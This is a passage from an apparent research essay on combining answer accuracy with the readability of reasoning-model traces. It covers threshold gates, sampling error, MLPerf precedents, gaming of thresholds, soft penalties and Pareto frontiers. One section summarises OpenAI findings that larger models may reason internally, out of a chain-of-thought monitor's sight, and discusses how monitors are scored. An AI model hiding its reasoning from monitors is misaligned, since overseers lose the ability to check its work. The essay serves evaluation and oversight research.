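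| Minimum on-language rate (t) | Winner | On-language rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32.9% | Skywork-OR1-32B, plain instruction | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| Above 32.9%, up to 95.8% | Skywork-OR1-32B, prefix | 95.8 | 29.6 |
| Above 95.8%, up to 97.9% | Distilled-R1-32B, prefix | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| Above 97.9% | None | – | – |

Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix is the most accurate passing configuration at every threshold t from 33 to 95. Three configurations pass at 95, but only Distilled-R1-32B with the prefix passes at 96, which lowers the best accuracy by 12.6 points. An evaluator who published only the ranking at t = 96 would leave out Skywork-OR1-32B, which solves 74% more problems than Distilled-R1-32B and misses the threshold by 0.2 points.

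The same threshold can also produce different winners on different benchmarks. On GPQA, Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix fails at t = 95 because its on-language rate is 94.7%, so Distilled-R1-32B wins with 33.4% accuracy, despite Skywork-OR1-32B's 39.8%. On the easier MGSM problems, Skywork-OR1-32B passes comfortably and wins by 0.2 points.

Gates have an advantage over the rescaled indices because, as long as t is a fixed number, adding a new model to the leaderboard never changes the order of the others.

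### Sampling error at the threshold

Skywork-OR1-32B clears a 95% gate on AIME by 0.8 points. Whether that margin means anything depends on the number of traces behind the 95.8%. For n independent traces:

standard error = √(T(1 − T) ÷ n)

XReasoning has 60 AIME problems. Qi and colleagues gave each problem in eleven languages and requested reasoning in eleven languages for each version, so the published average covers 121 traces per problem, or 7,260 in all. A rate based on one trace per problem would have a standard error of 2.6 points, far larger than the margin. With 7,260 traces, the standard error would be only 0.24 points if the traces were independent.

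They are not independent, because a problem that pushes the model into English in one language may well do so in others. If ρ is the correlation between traces for the same problem and m is the number of traces per problem, then:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results on versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.1, the 7,260 traces are equivalent to about 560 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.85 points. At a correlation of 1, the 121 versions of a problem would provide no more information than one version.

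An evaluator can allow for this error by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the measured rate, to reach t. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the measured rate minus 1.645 standard errors. For Skywork-OR1-32B, this bound is 95.4% if the traces are independent, so the model passes, but 94.4% if their correlation is 0.1, so it fails. The model needs the equivalent of about 1,700 independent traces to pass. The published averages don't include the correlation, so they aren't enough to determine whether it passes.

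The other remedy is to repeat the test, but this only helps if the results can change between runs. Qi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token, so a second run on the same problems should produce essentially the same traces. Shafique and Marchisio sampled at random with three seeds, and report that the average accuracy of their five reasoning models varied by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Repeated runs like these show how much the results vary on the same problems, but not how much they depend on which problems were chosen, so a model could pass every time on one set of 60 problems and fail on another.

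The choice of pass rule greatly affects which models pass. The table shows the chance of passing a 95% threshold for two hypothetical models with true rates of 94.5% and 95.8%. Each run uses fresh problems and has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points.

| Pass rule | True rate 94.5% passes (%) | True rate 95.8% passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run reaches 95% | 28 | 83 |
| The best of three runs reaches 95% | 62 | 99 |
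| The average of three runs reaches 95% | 15 | 95 |
| All three runs reach 95% | 2 | 57 |
| The lower bound of one run reaches 95% | 1 | 24 |
| The lower bound of the three-run average reaches 95% | Under 1 | 49 |

Averaging three runs works better than a single run for both models, so evaluators should do it when they have the resources. Allowing resubmission without recording the failures amounts to the best-of-three rule, under which the model that should fail usually passes. The lower bound protects readers well but rejects many models that deserve to pass. It makes sense where a pass serves as a safety assurance. For an ordinary leaderboard, averaging a preset number of runs seems better.

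None of these rules corrects a biased measurement. Qi and colleagues warn that their language detector can mislabel short formulas and mixed-language traces. If it wrongly failed 1% of the traces in the requested language and never passed a trace in the wrong language, Skywork-OR1-32B's true rate would be about 96.8%. The model should then pass at t = 96 as well, and testing it on more problems would not reveal the mistake.

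### MLPerf

MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software, is an established example of a minimum threshold with the roles reversed. Quality has to reach a target, and speed determines the ranking. Engineers can often make a model faster by running it at lower numerical precision, and without the quality target, the ranking would reward this even if it made the model less accurate.

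The consortium MLCommons (2026) added a test of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to version 6.0 of its inference suite, which measures how fast a system answers with a trained model. To qualify, a system must reach 82.92% on AIME 2024 with eight attempts per problem, 74.95% on GPQA-Diamond with five attempts, and 84.68% on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, with three. In the interactive version, 99% of requests must also get their first token within 2 seconds, and later tokens must take no more than 15 milliseconds each. In the server version, these limits are 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds.

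The accuracy targets are less precise than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so eight attempts at each give 240 answers, and 82.92% corresponds to 199 of them. The standard error could be as large as 2.4 points. A system whose long-run accuracy equalled the target would fail about half the time. MLCommons ran the reference model repeatedly before setting the thresholds, which helps make them sensible, but a submitter's own result still depends partly on luck.

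This is the first test in which MLCommons measures accuracy and speed on different data. It measures accuracy on hard problems with the model's reasoning effort set to high, and speed on summarising medical articles with the effort set to low. A submitter could therefore pass the accuracy threshold with one configuration and then run the speed test with a less accurate one. Two further checks are meant to prevent this. One measures accuracy on GPQA while the system runs in its speed configuration. The other requires the system's average output length in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference system's.

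A minimum threshold for reasoning traces needs the same protection, so the on-language rate and accuracy must come from the same responses, or at least from the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could report the on-language rate measured with the prefix and the accuracy measured without it, and Skywork-OR1-32B would pass a 95% threshold with a reported accuracy of 44.8%.

Systems that don't meet the rules can go in a separate list. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the Closed division requires everyone to use the reference model so that results can be compared directly, while the Open division allows a different model or retraining. Dell Technologies writes that in an earlier round, the accuracy limits did not apply to Open entries, but submitters still had to report the accuracy they obtained.

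MLPerf also has a training suite, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. According to Dell Technologies, the suite uses this measure instead of the amount of data processed per second because submitters can easily inflate the processing rate by using larger batches, while reaching the target is harder to fake.

In the November 2026 training round, Google reported that 640 of its chips had trained a coding model to the target accuracy of 0.69 in 18.02 minutes. The model reached 0.765. The extra 0.075 did not affect the ranking, which is how a minimum threshold should work, though it might have mattered to someone choosing a coding model.

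This precedent applies only partly to a leaderboard of reasoning models, which compares different models, because no reference run can determine how readable their traces ought to be. In the Closed division, every system runs the same model, so the reference run shows what a sound system can achieve. For example, an older version of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* sets the target for one image test at 99% of the model's full-precision accuracy.

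### Choosing and applying the threshold

Thresholds in research papers often have no justification beyond being round numbers. Shafique and Marchisio counted the languages in which a model's on-language rate fell below 90%, and they describe the 90% as an analysis hyperparameter, meaning a setting they chose for the analysis. Such a threshold is fine for describing results, but one that decides which models appear in a ranking needs a reason that someone outside the project could check.

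The best basis for choosing the threshold t is how many unreadable traces the reader can tolerate. A clinic worker who checks twenty answers a week would see about one unreadable trace a week at t = 95, and about one every five weeks at t = 99. Evaluators can ask such workers which rate they would accept. The measuring tool also limits how high t can go. The sentence-level detector that Zhao and colleagues used gave at most 97% even on English questions, so whether a model passed a 98% threshold on that score would depend mostly on the detector.

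Changing the measurement tool can also change which models pass. On the legibility grades that Emmons and colleagues collected, Qwen3 235B would pass a 95% threshold with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and fail it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The worst way to set the threshold t is to choose it after seeing the scores. On AIME, thresholds of 95 and 96 produce different winners, so anyone who knew the results could pick the winner by choosing between them and claim the difference was only rounding.

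A model's average can pass a threshold while several languages fall below it. When Qi and colleagues trained Distilled-R1-7B on 250 Thai examples and requested Thai reasoning, its on-language rate on AIME averaged 91.9% across eleven question languages, enough to pass a 90% threshold. But the rate was below 90% for five of those languages, and only 81.7% for Swahili questions. An average can also reject a model because of requests that few people would make. The version trained on 250 Japanese examples averaged only 65.0% because it rarely reasoned in Japanese when the question was in Bengali (1.7% of the time), although it did so for 98.9% of Japanese questions.

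Requiring every language to pass prevents high scores in some languages from hiding low scores in others, but it makes chance failures much more common. Suppose a model's true rate is 97% in each of eleven languages, and the evaluator tests 60 problems in each. Each language has about an 89% chance of reaching 95%, but the chance that all eleven do is only about 29%, so a model that deserves to pass in every language would usually fail. Using a 95% lower bound in each language would be stricter still, because two traces in the wrong language, instead of four, would be enough to fail.

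A separate gate for each language avoids most of these difficulties. Thai speakers get a ranking of the models that pass in Thai, based on Thai questions with Thai traces, and a failure in Swahili doesn't affect it. The samples for each language still have to be large enough. It also matters whether the gate covers the trace or only the final answer. On the hardest PolyMath problems, Shafique and Marchisio found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored at least 90% for the language of its final answers in all eight languages, but below 90% for the language of its traces in five of them.

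If evaluators leave out the models that fail, readers can't see how close those models came. Scoring them zero is worse if the results are later averaged. With a 95% threshold, Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix would score 29.6% on AIME, zero on GPQA and 71.9% on MGSM, an average of 33.8%. Distilled-R1-32B with the prefix would average 40.7%. Without the zero, Skywork-OR1-32B would average 47.1%, so missing the threshold by 0.3 points on GPQA reverses the overall order of the two models.

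A cap limits a failing model's score, for example to 20%. This keeps the model off the top of the ranking, but it could still outrank a weaker model that passed. Listing failing models separately with both scores, as in MLPerf's Open division, loses the least information. Readers who can manage with English traces can then find the most accurate model and see why it isn't in the main ranking.

If t was set according to what readers need, it should not be raised just because every model passes, since the models all meet that need and can be compared on accuracy. Better reasons to change the gate are that users' needs have changed, that the old problems have become so easy that they no longer reveal drifting language, or that a better detector has appeared. Any change should come with a new version number and recalculated results for the old models.

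For MLPerf's version 6.0 round, MLCommons (2026) introduced or updated five of its eleven datacenter tests, saying it wanted to keep up with changes in AI models. It added an interactive version of the existing DeepSeek-R1 test with the same accuracy requirements. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports on the next round, which followed within the year.

### Clustering just above the threshold

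A minimum threshold t gives developers a strong reason to raise a score from half a point below t to t, but no reason to raise it further. Other fields have used such thresholds for decades, and their effects on behaviour are well documented.

The closest parallel is the fuel economy of cars. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps. It is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon, $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Official labels create similar steps by rounding the rating to a whole number. Without manipulation, ratings should fall just below a step about as often as just above it. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted the ratings precisely enough to just qualify for a lower tax or a higher rating on the label.

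Schools responded to thresholds by changing which pupils they helped. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American schools faced penalties if too few pupils reached a proficiency level. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders tested in 2002, after the law came in, with those tested in 2001, matching pupils by their third-grade scores. It made a similar comparison for a local reform in 1996. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest, who had little chance of reaching the proficiency level soon.

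Waiting-time targets in English hospitals in the early 2000s provide evidence that targets can bring real improvement and also cause harm outside what they measure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines these targets, which came with public ratings and the threat of dismissal for managers. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. But some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the four hours had not yet started. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The evidence on gaming comes largely from audits and individual cases, so it is better evidence of what happened in some places than of how common gaming was.

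The fuel-economy result should transfer most directly. A developer can measure a model's on-language rate as often as it likes before submitting, and has many easy ways to adjust it. Adding one translated sentence to the start of the trace raised Skywork-OR1-32B's rate from 32.9% to 95.8%. Choosing among fifty saved versions of a model, or adding a few hundred training examples, could raise the rate by the last half-point needed to reach the threshold.

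The school result applies if a gate counts the languages in which a model passes. A developer would get more from raising French from 88% to 90% than from raising Telugu from 5% to 60%, although the Telugu improvement would help its speakers far more. A gate on the worst language reverses this incentive, since only that language's score matters. The hospital cases suggest that damage may appear in whatever the gate does not measure. For an on-language gate, that includes the trace's coverage, because a model can write its whole trace in perfect Thai while leaving out steps that a reader needs.

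These cases differ from model evaluation in other ways. A car's fuel rating or a hospital's waiting time is expensive to measure again, but an evaluator can run a model on new problems in an afternoon, which makes it easier to catch a model tuned to one set of questions. Clustering is harder to detect on a leaderboard, which may have only fifty entries, than in the large number of car models that Sallee and Slemrod could study. Suppose five entries scored within one point above t and none within one point below. If each was equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That would justify a closer look but would prove little. A cluster also doesn't have to mean cheating, because developers may have stopped improving the traces once they were good enough to pass the gate.

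### Graded tiers and soft penalties

Replacing the single threshold with several would reduce what is at stake at each boundary but add more boundaries to aim for. A leaderboard could rank models separately in a top tier from 95%, a second tier from 80% and a third below that. With the prefix on AIME, Skywork-OR1-32B would be in the top tier and Skywork-OR1-7B, at 84.1%, would be in the second instead of failing. A model that missed a boundary would drop one tier instead of losing its place in the ranking. But the Gas Guzzler Tax has many steps, and carmakers still aimed for them.

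A soft penalty removes the jump altogether by deducting something for each point that a model falls short. With a penalty rate λ, the score is:

S = A − λ × max(0, t − T)

A proportional version needs no separate rate because it multiplies accuracy by T ÷ t whenever T is below t. The table compares both versions with the gate on AIME at t = 96, where the gate caused the most trouble. The linear penalty deducts one point of accuracy for each point of shortfall in the on-language rate.

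| Configuration | Gate | Linear penalty, λ = 1 | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-32B, prefix | Fails | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Distilled-R1-32B, prefix | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Distilled-R1-14B, prefix | Fails | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, prefix | Fails | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, plain instruction | Fails | −18.3 | 15.4 |

Both penalties deduct very little for the 0.2-point shortfall, so Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix stays first. Distilled-R1-32B would take the lead only if the linear penalty rate exceeded 63. Measurement error also matters much less, because a small change in the measured rate now changes the score only slightly.

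The drawback is that accuracy can again make up for unreadable traces. Under the proportional penalty, Skywork-OR1-32B with the plain instruction scores higher than Distilled-R1-14B with the prefix, even though two thirds of Skywork's traces are in the wrong language. The linear penalty allows the same thing if λ is low, because below t it is a weighted index in which one point of accuracy is worth 1 ÷ λ points of trace score. When λ is less than about 0.24, the plain instruction replaces the prefix in first place. At that value, one point of accuracy is worth about 4.1 points of trace score, the same exchange rate at which the two tied under the arithmetic index.

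An evaluator can combine the two by setting a hard gate at a level no user would accept, such as 80%, and applying a soft penalty between 80% and 95%. Small shortfalls near the target then lower the score only slightly, and a model that mostly ignores the requested language can't make up for it with accuracy. A small difference around 80% can still decide whether a model passes, but in the AIME results with the prefix, the nearest configuration is more than four points above the gate.

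## Pareto frontiers

Unlike weighted indices, gates and soft penalties, a Pareto frontier doesn't require anyone to choose a number. It keeps accuracy and the trace score as separate axes on a plot. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

### Finding the frontier

To find the frontier, sort the models from most to least accurate, putting the higher trace score first if two tie. Then read down the list and keep each model whose trace score is higher than that of every model above it. On the AIME results from XReasoning, this gives:

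| Configuration | Accuracy (%) | On-language rate (%) | Best rate above it (%) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-32B, plain instruction | 44.8 | 32.9 | – | Yes |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, plain instruction | 31.2 | 27.6 | 32.9 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, prefix | 29.6 | 95.8 | 32.9 | Yes |
| Distilled-R1-14B, plain instruction | 27.2 | 40.9 | 95.8 | No |
| Distilled-R1-32B, plain instruction | 25.5 | 46.3 | 95.8 | No |
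| Distilled-R1-7B, plain instruction | 17.4 | 48.5 | 95.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, prefix | 17.2 | 84.1 | 95.8 | No |
| Distilled-R1-32B, prefix | 17.0 | 97.9 | 95.8 | Yes |
| Distilled-R1-14B, prefix | 14.4 | 95.9 | 97.9 | No |
| Distilled-R1-7B, prefix | 8.3 | 90.7 | 97.9 | No |
| Distilled-R1-1.5B, plain instruction | 4.8 | 49.0 | 97.9 | No |
| Distilled-R1-1.5B, prefix | 2.7 | 86.6 | 97.9 | No |

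Three of the twelve configurations are on the Pareto frontier, and Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix dominates seven of the other nine. The same three won at some weight in the arithmetic index and at some gate. Winners under both methods must come from the frontier, because a configuration that dominates another gets a higher index whenever both scores have some weight, and it passes every gate that the other passes.

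Joint accuracy can rank models differently from the frontier. Suppose one model scores 60% on both measures and succeeds on the same questions each time, so its joint accuracy is also 60%. A second model scores 70% on both, but only 50% of its answers are correct and have a passing trace. The second model dominates the first, yet the first is more useful to the doctor who must check the reasoning. If results for each question are available, a plot of accuracy against joint accuracy would help her more. On such a plot, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and M-Thinker-7B would both be on the frontier for MMATH.

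The frontier depends only on how the models rank on each axis, so it works with scores whose units mean little, such as legibility grades or transfer utility. Adding a model can remove others from the frontier, but it can't change whether one existing model dominates another.

### Frontier points that no weights select

An arithmetic index can't reach every point on a frontier. Suppose three models have these scores:

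| Model | Accuracy (%) | Trace score (%) | Index at accuracy weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 20 + 60w |
| Q | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| R | 20 | 80 | 80 − 60w |

No model dominates Q, but Q never comes first, because either P or R scores at least 50 whatever the weight. On the plot, points with the same index lie on a straight line, and the winner is the last point that the line touches as it moves outwards. Q can't be that point because it lies behind the line joining P and R, inside the convex hull (the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points). Das and Dennis (1997) explain geometrically, in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, why trying every weight finds the whole frontier only if the frontier bulges outwards.

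In the GPQA results from Qi and colleagues, Distilled-R1-14B under the plain instruction is one of four configurations on the frontier, with 40.5% accuracy and a 42.8% on-language rate, but no accuracy weight gives it the highest weighted score. It beats Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction only at accuracy weights below 0.43, and beats Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix only at weights above 0.98.

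Missing this point matters little, because few users would prefer it to Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix. A minimum threshold of 40% would select it instead, gaining 0.7 points of accuracy but losing 51.9 points of on-language rate.

A weighted arithmetic mean can fail to select a more attractive model. *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which covers a partly different set of models from their other, closely related study, measured FOTU, the help that a model's traces give a weaker model. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B had 70% accuracy and an FOTU of 50.3%, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 55% and 63.3%, and NVIDIA's small Llama-Nemotron-Nano had 37% and 84.4%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasonable compromise, but no weight selects it, because it beats GPT-OSS-120B only at accuracy weights below 0.46 and Llama-Nemotron-Nano only at weights above 0.54. A weighted geometric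 mean does select it at some weights, such as an accuracy weight of 0.45.

These figures probably make Llama-Nemotron-Nano look better than it is, because its FOTU covers only the 37% of questions that it solved. Any trace score that leaves out wrong answers, including the legibility grades, makes it easier for weak models to reach the frontier.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best-developed precedent plots accuracy against cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools for multi-step tasks. They ran 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000 in total.

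More expensive models were often no more accurate. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini matched GPT-5's 30% accuracy at about a fifth of the cost, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

Kapoor and colleagues draw the convex hull instead of the full frontier, because a user can mix two agents by choosing between them at random for each task. The same argument rules out Distilled-R1-14B on GPQA. Using Skywork-OR1-32B for every question, and adding the prefix to a random 16% of them, would match its on-language rate of 42.8% and give an accuracy of 51.4%, almost 11 points higher.

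Mixing works this way only when both scores are averages over all the questions, which FOTU is not. A mix of GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-Nemotron-Nano with 55% accuracy would appear to have an FOTU of 65.8%, higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528's 63.3%. But GPT-OSS-120B would supply over two thirds of the correct answers, so the mix's actual FOTU would be about 60.7%. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is therefore inside the hull even though no mix of those two models beats it.

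OpenAI's g-mean² has a similar problem because it multiplies two rates. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of positive cases and clears 50% of negative ones at one setting, and catches 50% and clears 90% at another. Each setting scores 0.45. If positive cases are equally common at both, an even mix of the two settings catches 70% and clears 70%, which scores 0.49. For scores like these, evaluators should plot the full frontier.

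Kapoor and colleagues also add a point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose not to run an agent. This removes cheap agents that achieve almost nothing. A plot of accuracy against trace interpretability needs a similar point, because a model with very low accuracy can easily be on the frontier. If Qi and colleagues had published only the plain-instruction results on AIME, five of the six models would have been on the frontier. They would have included the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had 4.8% accuracy, because its on-language rate was half a point higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

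A program that answers every question with one stock sentence in the requested language is the equivalent of not running an agent. Its on-language rate is 100% and its accuracy is zero. When this program is included, Skywork-OR1-32B is the only one of the six models on the convex hull of the plain-instruction results.

On the full set of twelve, Distilled-R1-32B with the prefix also stays on the frontier, but only narrowly. Using Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix for half the questions and the stock sentence for the rest would match Distilled-R1-32B's on-language rate of 97.9%, with an accuracy of 14.8% rather than 17.0%.

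This check can't remove a model that has a perfect trace score but solves only a few problems, such as Distilled-R1-7B after training on 250 Telugu examples. Excluding such a model requires a minimum accuracy, which someone has to choose.

### Hypervolume

Comparing whole sets of models, such as two developers' ranges, is harder because each set has its own frontier. Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number by measuring the area of the plot that the set covers. A set covers a point if one of its models is at least as good on both scores. The area also needs a lower corner, called the reference point. With the reference point at zero on both axes, the AIME frontier covers:

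(32.9 × 44.8) + (62.9 × 29.6) + (2.1 × 17.0) ≈ 3,371

The maximum hypervolume is 10,000. Each term is the area of a rectangle whose height is a configuration's accuracy and whose width is the on-language rate that configuration adds. A single model covers an area of A × T, so hypervolume ranks single models in the same order as the equal-weight geometric mean.

Exchange rates also exist for a set of models, though they are harder to see. Raising one model's accuracy by a point adds a strip of area as wide as the gap to its neighbour in on-language rate. Similarly, raising its on-language rate by a point adds a strip as wide as the gap to its neighbour in accuracy.

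| Frontier configuration | Area added by one point of accuracy | Area added by one point of on-language rate | Points of on-language rate worth one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-32B, plain instruction | 32.9 | 15.2 | 2.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, prefix | 62.9 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Distilled-R1-32B, prefix | 2.1 | 17.0 | 0.12 |

These rates depend on the gaps between neighbouring models, not on anyone's choice, so they change whenever a new model joins the frontier. A developer trying to raise the hypervolume would work on accuracy for Skywork-OR1-32B and on trace language for Distilled-R1-32B, even though that model already reasons in the requested language 97.9% of the time.

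The choice of reference point adds a further weighting. With the reference point at zero, the six configurations with the prefix have a hypervolume of 2,871 and the six with the plain instruction have 1,870. An evaluator who thinks a model with less than 25% accuracy is useless might raise the reference point to 25% on the accuracy axis. The prefix set then has a hypervolume of 441 and the plain set 672, so the order reverses, with the switch at about 20%. Anyone who publishes a hypervolume should therefore also publish the reference point and the reason for it, as they would for the weights in an index.

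### Luck and measurement error

Some models are on the frontier only by chance. Suppose the two scores are entirely unrelated. In a list sorted by accuracy, the model in position k has a 1 in k chance of having the highest trace score so far. The expected number of models on the frontier, out of twelve, is therefore:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12 ≈ 3.1

Three models are on the AIME frontier, which is almost exactly that number, so the plot is no evidence of a trade-off between the scores. The evidence of a trade-off on AIME is that the prefix raised the on-language rate and lowered the accuracy of all six models. Kapoor and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the models they tested were on the frontier for a typical benchmark, but unrelated scores could also easily produce a frontier that small.

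Very small differences can also decide which models are on the frontier. On MGSM, the two 32-billion-parameter models with the prefix nearly tie, and both are on the frontier. If they were really identical and the errors on the two axes were unrelated, one model would appear to dominate the other in half of repeated evaluations, and both would stay on the frontier in the rest.

The transfer results contain a more misleading case. Averaged over three datasets, OpenReasoning-32B has an FOTU of 54.2% and an accuracy of 51%, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 has 54.1% and 77%. OpenReasoning-32B is on the frontier because its FOTU is 0.1 points higher, although it is 26 points less accurate.

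That lead depends on which small model reads the traces. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini as the reader, OpenReasoning-32B scores 50.1% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 47.7%. With Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the scores are 50.3% and 59.2%, so DeepSeek-R1-0528 would dominate. Llama-Nemotron-Nano scores well below most of the other models with either reader in the same breakdown, which is hard to reconcile with its first place in the main results. Roytburg and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.55 between the two readers in this study, compared with 0.90 in their other study.

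A plot should therefore show error bars on both axes. To check more directly whether a model belongs on the frontier, the evaluator can draw a new set of problems at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both scores for every model. After doing this a thousand times, the evaluator can report how often each model was on the frontier. Drawing whole problems instead of single traces keeps all the translations of a problem together and accounts for both scores coming from the same responses. Resampling doesn't cover errors from the choice of rater or language detector, so those need a separate plot for each rater or detector.

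The range of each axis also affects how large a difference looks. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the vertical axes of their plots vary. One accuracy axis stops at about 8% and another at 70%, so the same distance on the page represents very different gains. A legibility axis from 97% to 100% would exaggerate tiny differences, much as rescaling does in an index.

### Prompts, reasoning effort and compute

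A single point per model can mislead because the user controls the prompt and often the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model reasons. On AIME, changing only the prompt moves Skywork-OR1-32B more than half the length of the on-language axis. A fair plot joins each model's points with a line and tests every model at the same settings. Otherwise, a developer who submits more prompts has more chances to reach the frontier by luck.

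The software around a model also matters. On a web navigation test, Kapoor and colleagues ran GPT-5 with one set of tools and prompts for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with another for $1,577. Accuracy differed by only two percentage points between the two.

Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The extra reasoning tokens may make the trace easier to monitor, but they look like waste on a plot of accuracy against cost.

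OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has the clearest evidence for this. The company found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. It then pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. A plot of the results has the average pass rate on GPQA, AIME and competitive programming on one axis and g-mean² on the other, and marks the points that another model dominates at the same capability.

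A smaller model run at higher effort could generally reach similar capability to a large model run at low effort. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more compute. OpenAI suggests that larger models may do more of their thinking internally, where a monitor can't read it.

OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute this switch requires and the small loss of capability it causes. A developer might be able to accept one but not the other.

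The evidence is suggestive but limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was out of line with the rest, perhaps by chance. The capability tests were similar to the training tasks, and the comparison doesn't account for how long a user waits for an answer. The plotted points are straight-line interpolations between the effort levels tested, so a developer may not get exactly the g-mean² shown.

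OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had used a hint, and letting the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort, without changing the original answer. A plot of accuracy against monitorability would show the improvement, but it would need a third axis to show the extra compute.

The unit for that axis affects which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on Kapoor and colleagues' frontier for one of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in dollars, and for three when they counted tokens. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release. Token counts are more stable, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, so token counts would understate the advantage of switching to a smaller model.

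Each added axis also makes the frontier less selective, because a model stays on it by beating each other model on at least one axis. With three unrelated scores, an average of 5.6 out of twelve models would be on the frontier, up from 3.1 with two. With more than three axes, the frontier might exclude few models.

### Choosing a model from the plot

The main advantage of a frontier is that it lets users see the available trade-offs before deciding which to accept. On AIME, the first step along the frontier lowers accuracy by 15.2 percentage points and raises the share of traces in the requested language by 62.9 points. The second step lowers accuracy by another 12.6 points and raises that share by only 2.1. Most people could judge those two steps without a formula, and more reliably than they could choose an accuracy weight in advance.

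But the frontier doesn't rank the models on it. A hospital buying one model still has to choose among them, and a developer comparing fifty saved versions of a model may find ten on the frontier. Any company with a model on the frontier can also truthfully advertise it as Pareto-optimal, even if the model solves almost no problems.

Readers may also ignore the second axis and rank the models by accuracy. There seems to be little direct evidence on how people use these plots. Kapoor and colleagues intend theirs to help practitioners choose a model that fits their budget, but don't report testing whether it does. Researchers themselves seem to find a single ranking hard to give up. Roytburg and colleagues argue that no model is the most legible overall, yet their main table lists the models by accuracy.

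In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose a layered display of agents' results that would include both a ranking and a frontier. It would start with a small headline table, followed by a plot of performance against cost, detailed panels for each aspect of performance, and then confidence intervals and significance tests. Entrants would also have to declare their reasoning mode and report how much their results vary between runs.

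This is a sensible way to serve readers with different amounts of time, and it would suit reasoning traces. But many readers would presumably stop at the headline table, which would rank by a new score:

(α × average performance) − (β × instability of rank on new tasks) − (γ × spread across tasks)

The three weights again determine how much of a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, and Patel and colleagues have not yet set them or tested the score. Also, because the confidence intervals come last, a reader who sees only the first two layers can't tell which differences are noise.

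In a competition with 149 teams, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on execution, though the second figure is very uncertain because it covers so few teams. A frontier drawn from public questions could change as much on new ones as these rankings did, so evaluators should redraw it on questions that developers have not seen.

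## What models learn when the rule is the training target

A rule that ranks finished models can also train new ones, by scoring each response while the model is still learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. GRPO, the method behind all the multilingual experiments below, takes eight attempts at each problem and compares each one with the rest of its group:

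advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. If the reward doesn't depend on the language of the trace, the model can change language without losing reward whenever that helps it get the answer right.

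### Three rewards on MMATH

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the rules as training targets. Their M-Thinker project started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 models. It trained them on translated maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, with 3,000 questions per language, and tested them in all ten languages of MMATH. The three rewards use the same c (correct answer) and t (here, trace and final answer both in the question's language) as joint accuracy:

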